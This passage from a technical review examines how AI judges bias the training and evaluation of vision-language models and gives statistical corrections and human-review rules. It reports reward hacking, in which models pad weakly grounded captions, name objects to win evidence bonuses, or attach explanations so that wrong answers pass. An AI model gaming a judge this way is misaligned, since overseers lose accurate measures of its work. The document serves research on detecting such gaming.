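The worry is that training on scores from a judge with informativeness bias will teach a model to write richer answers that are less faithful to the evidence. Several experiments come close to testing this, but none isolates the effect.

In *CapRL++*, Yang, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained a small captioning model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with different rewards. When the same model served as the judge, it favoured long captions, and the captioner learned to write long passages that the researchers describe as only weakly grounded in the image. When they used a specialised reward model, UnifiedReward, the captions shrank until the captioner wrote only ":description". The researchers attribute this to the short captions in UnifiedReward's training data.

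As a measure of caption quality, a text-only model answered questions about each image from the caption alone. Its average accuracy over 11 benchmarks was 39.9% with captions from the untrained model, 38.4% with those from the UnifiedReward version and 42.5% with the long-winded ones. The long captions were more useful than the originals, although they may have contained more false claims. A false claim lowers accuracy only if it leads to a wrong answer, so we can't tell from this result whether grounding fell.

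The paper's proposed method uses the question-answering test itself as the reward, and it reached 48.3%. The comparison favours this method because its training reward works in the same way as the test. On a separate caption benchmark, its factuality score rose by only 1.2 points, from 79.3 to 80.5, while its coverage score rose by 14.4. Even this reward needed a length penalty to stop the captioner from padding its text to cover more questions.

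In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. Their models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward scored only the form of the output and favoured refusals. Another also checked the answer for keywords from a reference, and a third added a keyword check for visual evidence. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged which answers counted as hacking. The table gives its verdicts on answers from the smallest trained model, which has 2 billion parameters.

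| Reward | Hacking on clear cases | Hacking on ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the output only | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| With keywords from a reference answer | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| With a keyword check for visual evidence as well | 27.7% | 36.7% |

"Ambiguous" here means close to the line between safe and risky, so the rates may not apply to blurred photos. The third row is still a useful warning, because asking for visual evidence made hacking more common. The model could get the bonus by naming objects without basing its answer on them.

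On questions about charts, the researchers replaced the keyword check with a vision-language judge, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the drop to the more reliable check, but the task had also changed. The judge that gave the reward was the same model they used as the evaluator in the safety experiments. If it also evaluated the chart answers, a model that had learned to get high scores from it would look more honest than it was.

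Training against a judge can also make answers too cautious. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) found that a single overall score can push a captioning model to reduce hallucinations by leaving out important details. But longer captions may have problems too. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites evidence that as a caption grows, the model relies more on its own text and less on the image. The paper also notes that in text-only work, rewarding length alone was found to reproduce most of the gain from human feedback, but nobody has cleanly repeated this finding for vision-language models.

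*Same Reward, Different Skills* reports that prolonged training on real images can erode a model's use of them while its benchmark gains persist, even though the training rewarded verifiably correct answers and used no AI judge. An experiment therefore needs a control to show that a judge caused a loss of grounding. Researchers could train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with an ordinary judge and one with a judge corrected for informativeness bias, then have people count the true and false visual claims in each copy's answers.

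Until someone does this, a team can check its own training runs for the problem. Yao and colleagues compare each answer with one the model gave before reinforcement learning, then calculate the failure rate among answers whose reward went up. If that rate is higher than the failure rate over all answers, the extra reward is going disproportionately to bad answers. People should check a sample of these answers, because another AI judge may make the same mistakes as the training judge. Averages can hide the damage. In Yao and colleagues' best setup, with a 32-billion-parameter model, answers improved slightly on average, but 26.4% of them got worse.

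### Why guessing pays

A judge can reward guessing even if it has no preference for detail. The average results from Cai and colleagues make this easy to calculate. When answers came with a chain of thought, the judges accepted 88.3% of the right ones and 71.4% of the wrong ones. Suppose a model can't read the last digit on a receipt, makes a guess that is right 20% of the time, and explains it. As an illustration, the average judge would accept

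0.20 × 88.3% + 0.80 × 71.4% ≈ 75%

of such guesses. If an accepted answer earns 1 point and a rejected one earns 0, saying "the digit is unreadable" pays only if the judge accepts that reply more than 75% of the time. The experiment included no abstentions, so a team has to measure this rate for its own judge.

In the same averages, judges accept correct answers about 17 points more often than wrong ones. Adding a chain of thought to a wrong answer raises its acceptance rate by about 14 points, and a model can learn to add one much more easily than it can learn to interpret images more accurately.

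Penalties for wrong answers help less than they should. The scheme described earlier takes away 3 points for a wrong answer, so that a model should answer only when it is at least 75% sure. With this judge, the model loses those points only when the judge rejects the answer. Answering therefore raises the model's expected score whenever the judge's acceptance rate is above 75%, and the model needs to be right only about 21% of the time to reach that rate.

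Restoring the intended threshold would require a penalty of about 5.3 points. Training could soon make that figure out of date, because a model that learns to write more convincing explanations raises its acceptance rate again. It is safer to include questions that people have already labelled unanswerable and give full marks for abstaining on them, regardless of the judge's verdict.

### Correcting a reported score

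The share of answers a judge accepts is a biased estimate of a model's accuracy. Consider a model that is right exactly half of the time. With the average rates from the same experiment, the judge would report

- 0.5 × 76.7% + 0.5 × 57.6% ≈ 67% without explanations
- 0.5 × 88.3% + 0.5 × 71.4% ≈ 80% with chains of thought.

The bias can reverse a ranking. In an illustrative case, a model that is right 90% of the time and gives answers without explanations would score 75%, while one that is right 30% of the time and explains its answers would score 76%. A better judge would make smaller errors.

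If the judge's error rates are known, the true accuracy can be recovered. Let θ be the true accuracy and p the share of answers the judge accepts. The accepted answers are the right ones that it didn't reject and the wrong ones that it failed to reject:

p = θ × (1 − false rejection rate) + (1 − θ) × (1 − correct rejection rate)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + correct rejection rate − 1) / (correct rejection rate − false rejection rate)

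Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for imperfect tests, such as those used in medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI judges. For the answers with chains of thought, p is 0.7985 before rounding, the correct rejection rate is 0.286 and the false rejection rate is 0.117, so

θ = (0.7985 + 0.286 − 1) / (0.286 − 0.117) = 0.0845 / 0.169 = 50%

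The correction works only if the error rates come from the same kind of answer. Suppose the team measured them on answers without explanations, where they were 0.424 and 0.233. The formula then gives

θ = (0.7985 + 0.424 − 1) / (0.424 − 0.233) = 0.2225 / 0.191 ≈ 116%

An accuracy of 116% at least reveals that something is wrong. The table shows that the same mistake can also produce believable numbers.

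| True accuracy | Judge reports, with chains of thought | Corrected with matching error rates | Corrected with rates from answers without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 10% | 81% |
| 30% | 76% | 30% | 99% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 116% |

A team should therefore measure the judge's error rates on answers from the models it is reporting on, in the format the judge will receive. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing one set of rates for several models assumes the rates are the same for each model. That is unlikely if some of the models explain their answers and others don't.

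The labelled answers must also be separate from those used to write the judge's prompt. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a text judge's prompt on 15 directories until the judge matched human labels 80% of the time. With the same prompt, it matched them 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

### How many human labels the correction needs

The error rates come from a sample, so they are uncertain, and the correction magnifies that uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval that takes this into account. Leaving out small adjustments for small samples, and writing CRR and FRR for the correct and false rejection rates, the 95% margin is

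1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × CRR(1 − CRR)/m₀ + θ² × FRR(1 − FRR)/m₁ ] / (CRR − FRR)

where n is the number of answers the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and right answers that people labelled. Scoring more answers with the judge shrinks only the first term. The division at the end does the damage. A judge that barely separates right answers from wrong ones has a small CRR − FRR, and dividing by 0.169 makes the margin about six times as wide.

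If the true accuracy is 50% and people have labelled 100 wrong and 100 right answers, the average judge gives a corrected estimate of 50% ± 32 points, even with an unlimited number of judged answers. Without the judge, people's labels for 200 randomly chosen answers would give a margin of ± 7 points.

A judge has to be quite accurate before the correction beats human labels alone. If the true accuracy is 50% and the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, the paper's condition requires about 85% accuracy on each. The researchers tested seven judges on text comparisons from Chatbot Arena, and none met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier text benchmark.

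On Chatbot Arena, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. In simulations, intervals calculated from the judge's raw score almost never contained the true value.

Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of label differently. It starts from the people's labels and uses the judge only to adjust for how the labelled sample happens to differ from the full set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* writes a refined version, PPI++, as

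θ = human accuracy on the labelled set + λ × (judge's acceptance rate on the full set − its rate on the labelled set)

Suppose people accept 50% of 200 labelled answers, while the judge accepts 80% of the same answers and 78% of all 10,000. The labelled sample was apparently slightly easier than the rest, so the estimate drops from 50% to 48% if λ is 1, or to 49.5% if λ is 0.25. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge is useless, λ is close to 0 and the estimate stays close to the 50% from people's labels.

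The next table compares approximate margins, calculated from the published error rates, for two judges under the same conditions and with chains of thought.

| Method, with 200 human labels | Average of 14 judges | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 6.9 points | ± 6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ± 32 points | ± 11 points |
| PPI++ | ± 6.8 points | ± 5.9 points |

PPI++ is the better choice when people can label a random sample of the answers being reported. The average judge adds almost nothing to those labels, but Gemini 3.1 Pro adds a modest amount.

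The Rogan–Gladen correction has an advantage over prediction-powered inference when the labelled answers come from an older or easier set. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows that the correction stays accurate when the share of right answers changes, as long as the judge's error rates don't, while prediction-powered inference becomes biased.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows the correction working under better conditions. GPT-5.4 classified 65,704 pairs taken from different reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 pairs with known labels, it correctly classified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the others. To calculate the intervals, the researchers redrew both the sample of papers and these two rates 10,000 times. The correction's denominator was about 0.84, compared with 0.17 for the average multimodal judge, so the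 correction added little uncertainty. The researchers still had to assume that the rates were the same across all the pairs.

### Confidence thresholds

Correcting the average score does not change any individual verdict. When individual verdicts matter, a team can let the judge decide the easy cases and send the others to people. The team can describe this system by its coverage, which is the share of cases the judge decides, and its selective error, which is the share of those cases the judge gets wrong.

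The simplest rule sends a case to a person when the judge's confidence is below a threshold. The team picks the threshold using one set of human-labelled cases, then uses another set to measure selective error, the error rate on the cases the judge decides. If the judge makes no errors in 60 decided cases, the team can be about 95% sure that the true error rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 decided cases without an error.

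Such a rule fails if the judge is confident about nearly everything, as Gemini 2.5 Flash was in the study by Kumar and colleagues. A 99% confidence threshold would have kept 83% of its scores. Even if these included all its exact matches with the single human annotator, at least 61% of the kept scores would have differed from the annotator's, and at least 15% would have been off by more than one point on the five-point scale.

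The rule can also fail when answers come with explanations. In JUPE, explanations changed some verdicts on wrong answers from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", so a system that sent only the "probably" verdicts to people would have passed all of these answers unchecked. If the judge will see explanations, the team should set the threshold on answers that include them.

### Conformal prediction sets

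Conformal prediction replaces the single verdict with a set of verdicts that the judge can't rule out. Suppose a judge gives probabilities to "accept", "reject" and "can't tell", and people have labelled 99 cases.

1. For each case, calculate 1 minus the probability the judge gave to the verdict that people chose.
2. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.72.
3. For a new case, keep every verdict with a probability of at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28.

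If the judge gives "accept" 0.60, "reject" 0.35 and "can't tell" 0.05, the set is "accept" or "reject", and the case goes to a person. If it gives "accept" 0.90, the set contains only "accept", and its verdict stands. As long as new cases resemble the labelled ones, the set will contain the human verdict at least 90% of the time on average.

That promise covers all cases together, including the ones sent to people. If half of the sets contain a single verdict, all of the misses could fall in that half, and the judge would then be wrong in 20% of the cases it decides. A team should measure the error rate on single-verdict cases separately.

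The sets are useful only if they are small. Most of the ranges that Kumar and colleagues found were wide, and a team with similar results that sent every wide-range case to a person would rarely use the judge.

### When several judges agree and are wrong

Another rule sends a case to a person when judges disagree. This rule depends on the judges making different mistakes. The table shows what three judges would do if each had the average acceptance rates for answers with chains of thought.

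| Rule | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 71% | 88% |
| Majority of three, independent mistakes | 80% | 96% |
| All three must accept, independent mistakes | 36% | 69% |
| All three must accept, identical mistakes | 71% | 88% |

A majority vote of the three judges would accept more wrong answers than a single judge, because each judge accepts a wrong answer more than half the time. It works better to accept an answer only when all three judges do, and to send disagreements to people. More than a third of the wrong answers would still pass without a human check, even if the judges' mistakes were unrelated.

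Real judges share some of their mistakes. With each type of plausible explanation, the acceptance threshold moved in the same direction for 12 of the 14 judges that Cai and colleagues tested. A persuasive wrong answer can therefore lead a panel to agree when a person should review the answer. The text judges described earlier converged on a shared judgment rather than the human one, which suggests that adding more similar models won't fix this.

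Changing what the judges see may produce more useful disagreements than changing the model. A team could run the judge once with the explanation and once without it. If the judge accepts the answer only with the explanation, a person should check whether the explanation points to real evidence. A third run with a blank image could catch answers that the judge accepts without needing the picture. This would add two calls per answer. The experiments tested these changes only as ways to study judges, so a team would have to measure how many errors they catch.

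### Checking some of the accepted answers too

None of these rules catches a wrong answer that the judge accepts confidently and consistently. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which a judge monitoring transaction agents reported no failures in a batch, though it was known to recognise only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper points out that nobody can put a limit on the true failure rate from such a report without independent human labels.

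People should therefore also check a random sample of all answers, including those the judge was sure about. If they find no failures in 200 randomly chosen accepted answers, the failure rate among accepted answers is probably below 1.5%. The random sample can also supply the labels for PPI++ or for estimating the judge's error rates.

The cases that the judge sends to people can't serve that purpose on their own, because they are harder than average and error rates measured on them don't apply to the rest. A team that wants to use both kinds of label has to record why each case went to a person. If a case was sent because the image didn't settle the question, one more opinion may not resolve it.
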